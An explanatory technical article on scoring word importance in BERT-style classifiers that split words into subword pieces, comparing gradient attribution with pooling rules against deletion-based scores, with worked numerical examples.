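# Word importance in classifiers that split words into subwords: deletion scores compared with gradient attribution

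## How a text classifier splits words into pieces

A text classifier is a program that sorts passages of text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate email. A common way to build one is to take BERT, a neural network that Google researchers pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, and train it a little further on labelled examples. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described this method in *BERT*.

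A word importance score is a number that measures how much one word contributed to a classifier's output on one text. If a sentiment classifier labels the review "The host was unaffable" as negative, most people would expect a high score for "unaffable" and a score near zero for "the".

People want word importance scores for several reasons. Someone debugging a classifier may suspect that it marks restaurant reviews as negative whenever they mention a certain town. An auditor may need to know whether a person's name affected a decision. Someone testing robustness wants to know which words to misspell or swap to see whether the label changes. Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, also cite users' trust and note that some countries legally require explanations in sensitive cases. All of these people ask about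 words, because they read and change words, but BERT's input consists of word fragments.

### From words to pieces

Older neural networks for text worked on whole words. They kept a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each word in the vocabulary, so scoring a word's importance meant examining a single vector. But a table of every word would have been too large. English has hundreds of thousands of base words, as the course text *Chapter 42* explains, plus inflected forms, names, new coinages and typos. Any word outside the table was replaced by a generic "unknown" entry, so the network could not distinguish between two different rare words.

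Splitting text into characters avoids the gap but makes the input long. A document of 1,000 words has roughly 5,000 characters, and the computation needed for attention (the operation that mixes information across the text) grows with the square of the length. According to the same course text, attention therefore takes 25 times as much computation on characters as on words. Subword methods are a compromise between the two. They give frequent words their own entries and build everything else from fragments. From here on, "piece" means either a fragment or a whole word that has its own entry.

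BERT splits words with WordPiece, an earlier Google method that Devlin and colleagues took from a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues. According to *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter in the online course of the software company Hugging Face, later models such as DistilBERT, MobileBERT and MPNet also use it. Google never released the code that learns the vocabulary, and Hugging Face calls its own account of that stage a best guess. The code that applies a finished vocabulary, which is the part that matters for importance scores, is public. Devlin and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 30,000, but the exact figure is 28,996 for the English model that keeps capital letters and 30,522 for the one that lower-cases everything.

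The procedure has two stages in the copy of BERT's tokeniser code on DagsHub. The first splits text at whitespace and punctuation, and the lower-casing version also converts capitals to lower case and removes accents. One of the code's tests checks that this stage produces hello, !, how, are, you and ? from "HeLLo!how Are yoU?" with stray tabs and line breaks added.

The second stage takes each word separately. In the description in Google Research's *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*, it is "greedy longest-match-first": find the longest string at the start of the word that matches a vocabulary entry, cut it off, and repeat on what remains. After the first cut, only continuation entries count as matches, and these carry the prefix ##. The example in BERT's tokeniser code, which epfLLM's *megatron.tokenizer.bert_tokenization.WordpieceTokenizer* reproduces, is the word "unaffable":

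1. Look up unaffable, then unaffabl, unaffab and so on, dropping a letter each time. The first match is un. The letters "affable" remain.
2. Look up ##affable, then ##affabl, and so on down to ##aff, which matches. The letters "able" remain.
3. Look up ##able. It matches, and nothing remains.

The result is un, ##aff, ##able. The procedure never goes back to check whether a shorter first piece would give a better split overall, and it has no information about meaning or grammar. If at some point no entry fits, the whole word becomes the unknown token. TFLiteElixir, a software library with a version of the same tokeniser, gives "unaffableX" as an example, presumably because its lower-case vocabulary has no capital X.

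That library also splits "unaffable" differently, into una, ##ffa, ##ble. The two splits cannot come from the same vocabulary, because the longest-match rule will never stop at un if una has an entry. So un, ##aff, ##able illustrates the procedure, but a particular BERT model may well produce the other split. Both splits have three pieces. With the illustrative one, the four words of "The host was unaffable" become six pieces: the, host, was, un, ##aff, ##able.

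### From pieces to a probability

BERT adds two special tokens to the six pieces, a classification token (CLS for short) at the front and a separator at the end, which makes eight positions:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece | CLS | the | host | was | un | ##aff | ##able | separator |
| Word | none | The | host | was | unaffable | unaffable | unaffable | none |

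Each piece has a learned vector in a table, its embedding, with 768 numbers in the smaller of the two models that Devlin and colleagues describe. BERT adds a second learned vector for the position, without which "the host was" and "was the host" would look the same, and a third that separates first from second text when the input is a pair. The input at position i is therefore

xᵢ = T(pieceᵢ) + O(i) + G

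where T is the table of piece embeddings, O the table of position vectors and G the segment vector, which is constant for a single text. At this point ##able has the same T vector in every word that contains it. It has to serve for all of them, as Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) observe in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations*. They give the example of "hitchhiking", which BERT's tokeniser splits into hitch, ##hi, ##king, where the last piece has nothing to do with kings.

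The smaller BERT has twelve layers. Each layer uses attention to recompute the vector at every position, mixing in information from all the other positions, on both sides, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. After a layer or two, the vector at ##able can carry information about un and host. No layer merges the three positions of "unaffable" into one, so anyone who wants a single vector for the word has to build it afterwards.

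For classification, only the last vector at the CLS position goes forward. Call it C. A final layer multiplies C by a matrix of learned weights and produces one number per label, the logit. Logits can take any value, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, negative (logit z₁) and positive (logit z₂), the probability of negative is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

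Suppose the review gets logits of 2 for "negative" and −1 for the other class. The probability of "negative" is about 0.95. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5 increases that probability only to about 0.998. Because a large change in the logit can produce a small change in the probability, anyone computing importance scores must choose which one to treat as the output.

A forward pass is one complete run from pieces to output. A backward pass starts at that output and works back through the layers. It uses the chain rule of calculus to find how fast the output would change if each earlier number changed slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient. If the rate for one number in the embedding of ##aff is 0.2, then raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.002. Training uses backward passes to adjust the model's weights. Gradient attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses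 the rates for the input embeddings.

One backward pass computes all of these rates, 768 for each of eight positions, for a total of 6,144 numbers for a four-word review. The word "unaffable" has 2,304 of them, in three separate blocks of 768.

### Which words come apart, and how often

The words that get split are mostly rare. Garí Soler and colleagues collected pairs of English nouns from the dictionary database WordNet and looked up their frequencies. Among nouns with a single meaning, the average frequency was 3.75 in pairs that BERT's tokeniser left whole and 1.54 in pairs where it split both nouns, on a logarithmic scale of occurrences per billion words. Undoing the logarithm gives about 5,600 occurrences per billion against 35, roughly the difference in frequency between "oatmeal" and "myxomatosis". Their examples of split words include tomfoolery (tom, ##fo, ##ole, ##ry) and the more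 familiar ashtray (ash, ##tray).

Technical terms also split if they were uncommon in the text used to build the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *tokenizer summary* shows "GPU" split into gp, ##u. Inflected forms are less predictable. "Carries" has its own entry, while "multiplying" becomes multi, ##ply, ##ing. Misspellings usually split because they are rarely frequent enough to have their own entry. This matters to the robustness tester, whose edits change the number of pieces as well as the word.

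Names and compounds split into the most pieces in languages that build long words. *Transformer debugging* (2023) runs a German BERT on a seven-word sentence about the spa town of Freudenstadt. The tokenizer splits four of the words, so the seven words become eighteen pieces. The town's name and "Kneippkurort", a type of health resort, each become four pieces.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023) found in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that BERT's tokeniser split 8% of the words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American prose, and 8% in LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook transcripts. It split 19.6% of the words in a set of short constructed English sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". The higher figure may be the better guide for importance scores. Words like "the" and "was" make up much of any text and almost never split, but the words that decide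 a label are often more specific, so the share of them that split is probably above 8%. This is an inference, since the counts cover all words.

Words in other languages split far more. Ács (2019), in *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary*, ran multilingual BERT, which has 119,547 pieces for 104 languages, over hand-annotated text in 54 of them. Continuation pieces made up 13.1% of all pieces in English and 67.3% in Tamil. English therefore had about 15 continuation pieces per 100 words, so at most about 15% of its words were split, while Tamil had more than 200 per 100 words. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, found the same pattern with a similar method. Multilingual BERT produced the fewest pieces per word in English, and it split Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish words into many more pieces than tokenisers made for those languages did. The researchers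 attributed English's low count to its large share of the training text and its sparse inflection.

The words a researcher chooses to study can split into more pieces than average. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) examined target words in 42 languages, chosen to test grammatical features. Multilingual BERT split the average English target into 2.05 pieces and the average Greek one into 4.75.

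Newer, larger vocabularies have reduced splitting but not ended it. In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) measured six tokenisers of large language models, with vocabularies four to eight times the size of BERT's, and still counted 1.22 to 1.27 pieces per English word. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) reports 1.3 pieces per word in English and 1.7 in German for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but warns that such figures are better for comparing tokenisers within a language than for comparing languages. These models use a different subword method from WordPiece, which is still used. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a language model for Latin, compares twelve tokenisers, including some from BERT models. The English BERT tokeniser split Latin into more pieces per word than any other single-language tokeniser in the comparison.

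### The mismatch between pieces and words

A person who asks why the review was classified as negative wants to know about its four words, but the gradient has six blocks, one per piece, plus two for the special tokens. Three of the blocks belong to "unaffable", and the model doesn't determine how to combine them into one number, so someone has to choose a pooling rule, such as a sum or a maximum. Even if each piece's score is sensible, the sum may not be a sensible score for the word. Kauf and Ivanova found this problem in a related task, measuring how predictable a sentence is under BERT. The usual method hides one piece at a time, has BERT predict it from everything else, and adds up the log-probabilities. "Souvenir" splits into so, ##uven, ##ir, and the first piece is easy to guess when the last two are visible. Each score was correct for its piece, but the total made an unexpected word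 look highly predictable.

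## Getting one gradient score for a word made of several pieces

The three pieces of "unaffable" have 2,304 gradient numbers, 768 for each piece. Two steps reduce these to one score for the word. The first turns each piece's 768 numbers into one score, and the second combines the three piece scores with a pooling rule. A word with a single piece, such as "host", needs no pooling. Both steps discard information, and each can use any of several reasonable formulas, which can rank the words of the same review differently.

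### From 768 numbers to one

Write f for the output, say the logit for "negative". Write xᵢ for the embedding at position i and gᵢ for the gradient there, so that gᵢₖ is the rate at which f changes with the k-th number in xᵢ. With d = 768 dimensions, the usual formulas for a piece score sᵢ are:

- L1 norm: sᵢ = Σₖ |gᵢₖ|
- L2 norm: sᵢ = √(Σₖ gᵢₖ²)
- mean: sᵢ = (1/d) Σₖ gᵢₖ
- gradient times input: sᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ gᵢₖ

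The two norms measure sensitivity. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which f can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when each of the 768 numbers may move by the same small amount. Neither norm can be negative, so neither distinguishes a piece that pushes the review towards "negative" from one that pushes it away. Gradient times input keeps the sign, and gives a straight-line estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

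These scores can differ even in sign. Suppose a piece has a three-number embedding x = (0.5, 1, −2) and gradient g = (0.2, −0.1, 0.05). The gradient's L1 norm is 0.35, its L2 norm is about 0.23 and its mean is 0.05. Gradient times input is 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10 = −0.10. The piece therefore appears to support the label when scored by the mean, but to count against it when scored by gradient times input.

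Gradient times input also requires choosing which input vectors to multiply by the gradient. BERT adds the piece, position and segment vectors, so all three have the same gradient, but their products with it differ. Malkiel and colleagues use the sum of the piece and position vectors. Using the piece vector alone would give different scores from the same backward pass.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the model only near the actual input, which can mislead when the output has levelled off. For example, the review from the previous section has logits of 5 and −1, a gap of 6, which makes the probability of "negative" 0.998. With a gap of 0, the probability would be 0.5, so the gap accounts for about 0.498. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so gradient times input gives only 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015.

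Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is a remedy for this. It starts from a baseline input X′ that is supposed to contain no information, moves in a straight line to the real input X, and averages the gradient along the way. The formula, as Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, give it, is for each number in each embedding

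IGᵢₖ = (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂xᵢₖ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a finite number of points on the line. In the example with the logit gap, the method returns the full 0.498. Adding the 768 values at a position gives one score for the piece.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores over all positions and dimensions add up to f(X) − f(X′), the difference between the output on the real text and the output on the baseline. This total includes the scores of the two special tokens, which belong to no word, so the word scores alone usually don't add up to f(X) − f(X′). Gradient times input scores aren't guaranteed to add up to this difference even when the special tokens are included.

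Common choices for the baseline are vectors of zeros, the token that pads short texts to a fixed length, and BERT's mask token. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that the mask token works better for BERT than the other two, which perform similarly. In their own test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with no mask token, zeros did better than padding.

### How much the first reduction matters

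Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured the effect of collapsing the dimensions in different ways. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, one of them multilingual BERT, to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They computed word scores for English test sentences and for their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, matched the words with a word-alignment program, and correlated the scores. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for inputs that mean the same thing.

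For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.06 with the mean over dimensions and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, it was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. Both operations apply to the products xᵢₖgᵢₖ, not to the gradient alone. The mean of those products is the standard gradient-times-input score divided by 768, which leaves every ranking unchanged, so the 0.06 applies to the standard formula.

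The cause seems to be that positive and negative gradient entries cancel when averaged, leaving a small remainder. Zaman and Belinkov also tested saliency, which first takes the absolute value of each entry, so nothing can cancel. It scored 0.57 with either reduction.

The L2 norm's 0.72 does not prove that it is faithful. Zaman and Belinkov's notion of faithfulness requires consistency across translations, but a useless score can be consistent too. Word length would probably correlate well between English and German, so an unsigned score that partly tracks a word's length or rarity would also get credit for consistency. When they ran a more conventional test, removing the top-scoring words and measuring the fall in the model's confidence, the gap between the two reductions almost vanished, with 0.295 for the mean and 0.315 for the L2 norm. They attribute this to the test, arguing that removing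 words creates unnatural sentences and that the resulting noise hides the differences between methods.

Their figures also include occlusion, which covers up part of the input and measures the change in the output. It scored 0.15 on the translation test, above gradient times input with the mean and far below it with the L2 norm. When they compared scores with words that people had highlighted as evidence, occlusion scored 0.55, against 0.40 for gradient times input with the mean and 0.65 with the L2 norm. On both tests, whether gradients beat occlusion depended on how the researchers collapsed the dimensions.

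In an older experiment, by contrast, gradient times input did best. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, built artificial medical records from real sentences and labelled them septic or not by a fixed rule, so they knew which words mattered. They trained LSTMs, an earlier kind of network, that read whole words. In one of these, the top-ranked words matched 50% of the right ones with gradient times input, 38% with the L2 norm and 34% with a plain sum of the gradient. Gradient times input also did best in the other networks. In one example they examined closely, the plain sum and gradient times input often gave the same word opposite signs, as in the toy calculation above.

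The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because their methods differ. Sushil and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of the final score, so a strongly negative word counted as important, whereas Zaman and Belinkov correlated signed scores. Sushil and colleagues also use "L2" for the gradient alone, while Zaman and Belinkov use it for the gradient multiplied by the embedding.

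### From pieces to a word

Suppose the first reduction is settled and the piece scores are gradient times input for the "negative" logit. The following values for "The host was unaffable" are invented:

| Piece | the | host | was | un | ##aff | ##able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The three single-piece words keep their scores under every rule. "Unaffable" does not:

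| Pooling rule | Score of "unaffable" | Rank among the four words |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.30 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.017 | 3 |
| Minimum | −0.15 | 4 |

The word most readers would call decisive can rank anywhere from first to last, even though the gradient is the same in every row. With the sum or the mean, "host" ranks first.

The sum estimates the whole word's net effect on the logit, while the largest absolute value measures only the strongest piece and ignores how much the other pieces cancel it. That cancellation may be real. If ##aff and ##able do lower the logit in this context, the whole word contributes less than un does alone, and 0.05 is a fair description of its net effect. The largest absolute value is therefore not necessarily right, even though it matches intuition.

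Each rule also has a bias that depends on the number of pieces, which is clearest with norms because they are never negative. If every piece in a text has an L2 norm of 1, a sum gives a three-piece word a score of 3 and a one-piece word a score of 1. Rare words split into more pieces, so ranking words by summed norms partly ranks them by rarity. One possible defense of the sum is that a word with three embeddings has three places where a change could affect the output. Treating the three-piece word as one vector of 2,304 numbers and taking its L2 norm gives √3, or about 1.7, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

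Taking the mean removes this bias but introduces another, because low-scoring pieces dilute a high-scoring one. If one piece of a word scores 0.9 and the other two score 0, the mean is 0.3, and the word ranks below a single-piece word that scores 0.4. A fourth piece scoring 0 would lower the mean to 0.225 without changing the evidence. This matters most for words in which one piece carries the signal, such as a negating prefix followed by fragments that mean little on their own.

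Taking the maximum avoids dilution but slightly favors long words, because a word with more pieces has more chances of a high score. If piece scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, one-piece words would score 0.5 on average and three-piece words 0.75. When scores are signed, "maximum" can mean either the highest value or the one furthest from zero. For a word with piece scores of +0.05 and −0.40, the first definition gives +0.05 and the second gives −0.40.

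### What researchers have chosen

All the main rules appear in published work, usually in a sentence or a footnote. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, studied programs that try to fool a classifier by replacing words with near-synonyms. Some first rank the words to decide which to replace. One ranking uses the norm of the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and they say in a footnote that they average over a word's subwords. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did much the same with the L1 norm.

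"Average over the subwords" can mean averaging the norms of the pieces' gradients or taking the norm of their average gradient. If a word has two pieces whose gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction, the first method gives the norm of either gradient and the second gives zero. The second score is never larger than the first.

Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, summed the scores of each word's pieces. They trained BERT to predict whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing, then used gradient times input to find the words behind the prediction. They compared the results with 1,321 spelling corrections and 6,741 deletions made by professional editors. Ranking words by the magnitude of the score matched the editors' changes better than ranking by the signed score. The spelling results may overstate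 how well summing works, because misspelt words usually split into several pieces and the magnitude of a sum tends to grow with the number of pieces. Stevens and Su did not try a mean on the same gradients, which would have shown how much this helped.

Malkiel and colleagues use the highest score among a word's pieces as the word's score, though their method allows any predefined function for this step. The method explains why BERT rates two paragraphs as similar. In their example, "playing" splits into "play" with a score of 0.1 and "ing" with 0.8, so the word gets 0.8. The sum would have been 0.9 and the mean 0.45. Their method sets negative products to zero before adding up the dimensions, then rescales everything to lie between 0 and 1, so it can't produce negative scores. This makes the maximum safer for them than for someone with signed scores.

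Many users now leave this choice to their software. Interpreto, an open-source library for explaining language models, is described in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025). By default, it multiplies gradients by inputs and reports scores for whole words, because subwords "can be difficult to interpret". It uses the logit as the output. To combine subword scores, it offers the mean (the default), maximum, minimum, sum and a "signed maximum". The example in Interpreto's *attribution walkthrough* uses the signed maximum, so a user who copies it may get different rankings from one who keeps the default, even with the same model and text. Inseq, another library, has its own component for merging subwords and an absolute-maximum function.

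According to Interpreto's *API* page, gradient methods need this setting because the library can form word scores for them only afterwards, by aggregating the token scores. Methods that hide parts of the text can hide all the pieces of a word together, which gives a word score directly.

### Tests of the pooling rule

None of these works compares ways of joining pieces into words, with everything else held fixed, to see which gives the better ranking. The closest is an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who pooled tokens into whole examples rather than words. They gave language models prompts with ten or more worked examples, all but one of which fitted two possible rules. The remaining example showed which rule was correct, and an attribution method succeeded if it ranked that example at or near the top. The researchers scored each example by summing its token scores. They then repeated the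 test with the maximum token score, and again after averaging the token embeddings and treating each example as one unit. The overall pattern was the same each time.

That is reassuring, but it may not carry over to words. The examples within a prompt were mostly about the same length, so a rule that favours long units could rarely reorder them. Another test in the same paper used units of unequal length. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the test measured the share of the total score that fell on the reasoning rather than on the examples. With integrated gradients, the share was 42.9% under the sum and 7.5% under the maximum. With the gradient norm it fell from 35.4% to 19.2%, while with gradient times input it barely changed (23.0% and 23.1%). Erasing text and measuring the change gave 82.1% under both. Words in a review vary from one piece to four or more, so they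 are more like the units in this second test, though on a smaller scale.

Evidence at the level of words comes from a method that does not use gradients. DePass, which Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, describe, splits the vectors inside a language model into parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts forward through the layers. At the end, each token has a share of the output logit, and the shares add up to the whole. The method can also treat all the pieces of a word as one part from the start. Hong and colleagues show both versions for two prompts, "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is":

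| Word | Piece scores | Sum | Largest | Score as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.16 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.85 |
| Darrieux | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 2.69 | 4.12 |

No simple rule turns the piece scores into the unit scores. The unit scores for "Catalonia" and "Darrieux" fall between the largest piece score and the sum of the piece scores, while the unit score for "Danielle" is higher than both. The difference arises in the feedforward networks, where DePass uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output among the parts, so two small parts don't get the same combined share as one merged part. These details are specific to DePass, and three words are a small sample, but the examples show that scoring the pieces and then pooling can give a different result from scoring the whole word, even in a method whose piece scores add up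 exactly.

Hong and colleagues find it partly useful that scores are spread across pieces, since a high score on one piece may show what triggered the model's memory of the whole name. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) makes a similar case for Turkish, whose words carry a lot of grammar. With a tokeniser that follows the boundaries between stems and suffixes, negation markers received strong weights of their own, and suffixes influenced decisions when the stems were not decisive. Pooling the scores for each word would have hidden these effects. The evidence is heatmaps for selected examples, and it applies less well to BERT, whose pieces often have no meaning.

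### Whether gradients can score a word at all

People who prefer deletion sometimes argue that gradients cannot give a score for a word, only for pieces. That is too strong. Imagine a dial t that scales all three embeddings of "unaffable" at once, with t = 1 for the real input. The rate at which the output changes as the dial turns is

df/dt = x₄·g₄ + x₅·g₅ + x₆·g₆

at t = 1, which is the sum of gradient times input over the three pieces. This is a true derivative for the whole word, and it requires no separate pooling step. The sum also keeps the total intact for integrated gradients, and it has a further justification as a rough approximation to deleting the word. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, likewise add up the pieces of a word when they work with Shapley values, another kind of score whose total equals a change in the output.

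So for signed scores, there is a good case for using the sum rather than the mean or the maximum. But that case assumes we want to measure the effect of scaling the embeddings together. We could instead use the same 2,304 numbers to measure how sensitive the output is to any change in the word. That calls for a norm, and the sum then favours words with many pieces. The pooling rule affects only texts in which at least one word splits. For such texts, a gradient-based ranking is hard to interpret unless its author reports both how they reduced each piece's gradient to one score and how they pooled those scores.

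## Scoring a word by deleting it

A more direct way to score "unaffable" is to delete it from the review and run the classifier again. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the word's deletion score is 0.50. Researchers also call this method leave-one-out, occlusion or erasure. It needs no gradients, and it needs no pooling rule because deleting the word removes all three of its pieces at once.

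The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the text into words and fix the list, recording where each word starts and ends.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and store its output for one label, usually the label it predicts.
3. Remove one word, with all its pieces.
4. Tokenise the shortened text from scratch and run the classifier on it.
5. Subtract the new output for the same label from the stored one.
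6. Put the word back, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other word.
7. Rank the words by their scores.

As a formula, with t for the text and t∖wⱼ for the text without its j-th word, the score is

D(wⱼ) = f(t) − f(t∖wⱼ)

In the gradient formulas, f took embeddings as input. Here f takes raw text and returns the model's output, with tokenising as its first step. Each term on the right is a single number however many pieces the deleted word had, so there are no piece scores to sum or average. If the tokeniser split "unaffable" into una, ##ffa, ##ble instead, the calculation would be the same, but the result might differ because the model may respond differently to different pieces.

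With invented probabilities, the running example looks like this:

| Word removed | Text the classifier reads | Probability of "negative" | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | The host was unaffable | 0.90 | |
| unaffable | The host was | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| host | The was unaffable | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| was | The host unaffable | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| The | host was unaffable | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Scoring four words takes five runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one with each word deleted. A positive score means the word supported the label, and a negative score means the label became more probable without it. The four scores add up to 0.55, but this total has no particular meaning, unlike the total of integrated gradients.

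### Where the method comes from

Scoring a feature by removing it predates BERT. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who measured a feature's relevance by how much a prediction changes when the feature is unknown. Because few classifiers accept unknown values, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also suggested retraining the classifier without the feature, or averaging its predictions over the feature's possible values, weighted by how common each value is. Removing a word from text is easier because a text classifier can still process the sentence without it.

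Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words in film reviews. Their score is the proportional change in the negative log-probability of the correct label, averaged over all the test sentences that contain the word. It therefore describes a word across a dataset, rather than in one text as D does. Its scale is also very different from D's. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in their best network and 3.3 in their simplest. Scores can exceed 100 because the method divides by the original negative log-probability, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident. Erasing a word gives a score of about 103 if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.35, but only about 1 if it falls from 0.60 to 0.35.

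Li and colleagues also used negative scores to find the causes of errors. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83. The network did better without it, presumably because "skip" usually appears in warnings to stay away.

The version that many later programs copied comes from TextFooler, which tries to fool a classifier by replacing important words with near-synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can see a classifier's output probabilities but not its inner workings. They used deletion because such an attacker has no access to gradients, and wrote that choosing the important words would be "trivial" with them. They used the same score on BERT and on two networks that read whole words. The early work on deletion therefore produced one number per word as a by-product, not as a response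 to the pooling problem.

### TextFooler's extra term

TextFooler's score is the ordinary deletion score as long as the predicted label stays the same. Write F_Y for the probability of the original label Y. If removing word w changes the prediction to another label Z, the score has a second part:

I(w) = [F_Y(t) − F_Y(t∖w)] + [F_Z(t∖w) − F_Z(t)]

Deleting "unaffable" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.40 and raises the probability of "positive" from 0.10 to 0.60, so the label flips. The score is the drop for the old label plus the gain for the new one: (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00.

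With two labels, the extra term doubles the score of every word whose removal flips the label, but the ranking stays the same because those words already had the largest drops. With more labels, the ranking can change. For example, a news classifier might give an article probabilities of 0.50 for "world", 0.30 for "sports", 0.15 for "business" and 0.05 for "science". Removing one word changes these to 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20. The label is still "world", so the word scores 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22. Removing another word gives 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, which flips the label to "sports". This second word scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and ranks higher, although removing it lowers the probability of "world" by less than half as much. The extra term is useful to an attacker, who wants to change the label, but the plain deletion score is better for finding which words supported "world".

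Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in *BufferSearch* that they follow TextFooler, but they print the second bracket with its terms swapped, as F_Z(t) − F_Z(t∖w). "Unaffable" would then score 0.50 + (0.10 − 0.60) = 0. With two labels the brackets always cancel, so every word whose deletion alone flips the label would score zero. This may be a misprint, but code written from the printed formula would put the most important words at or near the bottom of the ranking.

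TextFooler also discards common function words after ranking, to avoid ungrammatical replacements. Jin and colleagues give "the", "when" and "none" as examples. This step is unsuitable when the goal is to explain a prediction, because "none" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Ways of taking a word out

Erasing is only one removal operator. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare five: erasing, putting in BERT's mask token, setting the embedding to zeros, hiding the position from attention, and averaging over plausible replacements. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, use erasing, the unknown token and the padding token, the last as a stand-in for zeros. For "unaffable", which occupies positions 4 to 6, the main options have these effects:

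| Removal operator | What is left of "unaffable" | Position of the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | nothing | moves from 7 to 4 |
| Special token for each piece | three copies of the token | stays at 7 |
| Special token for the word | one copy, at position 4 | moves from 7 to 5 |
| Zero vector | position and segment vectors only | stays at 7 |
| Attention mask | three pieces that no other position can read | stays at 7 |

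The special token can be the unknown, mask or padding token. BERT's pretraining used the mask token constantly, but a classifier's training examples normally don't contain it. The unknown token is rare in English text, because WordPiece can build almost any English word from pieces. The padding token normally comes after the end of a text, where the attention mask hides it. If a program puts it in the middle of a sentence without changing the attention mask, the model processes it like any other piece.

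The score is one subtraction however many mask tokens replace the word, but the number of tokens affects the input. Replacing a three-piece word with three mask tokens keeps the rest of the sentence in position, but the input still shows that the word had three pieces, and such words are usually rare. A single mask token removes this information but shifts everything after it.

The choice of operator can change the scores considerably. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) used a RoBERTa-based classifier to score the words of a negative film review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The highest word score was 1 when they erased words and 0.35 when they replaced them with the unknown token. A deletion score therefore means little without the name of its operator, and scores from different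 operators shouldn't be ranked together.

Harbecke and Alt's own method replaces the word with alternatives suggested by a language model, then subtracts the average output for those replacements from the output for the original text. For "forced", the suggestions included "cold", which left the review negative, and "warm", which made it positive. The score measures how much "forced" matters compared with other words that could have replaced it. "Forced" scored highly with this method but not when they erased it.

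Erasing the word is the simplest operator and works with any classifier that accepts text, including one on a remote server. The attention mask requires access to the model's inputs, but it keeps the other words in their original positions. Neither operator produces an ordinary sentence, and this may distort the scores.

### Which output to subtract

The output can be a probability, a logit or the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Smaller studies often use probabilities, while Pham and colleagues use log-odds. In log-odds, the running example gives 2.60 for "unaffable", 0.38 for "host", 0.11 for "was" and 0 for "The". Within one text, probabilities and log-odds always rank the words in the same order, because log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. The proportions change, however, with "unaffable" scoring 12.5 times as much as "host" in probabilities and about 7 times as much in log-odds.

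The choice between probability and log-odds can also change the order of words from different texts. A fall from 0.998 to 0.990 and a fall from 0.550 to 0.542 both lower the probability by 0.008, but in log-odds the first is about fifty times as large. Anyone ranking words from many reviews together should decide beforehand whether a small change in probability should count for so much more when the prediction is confident.

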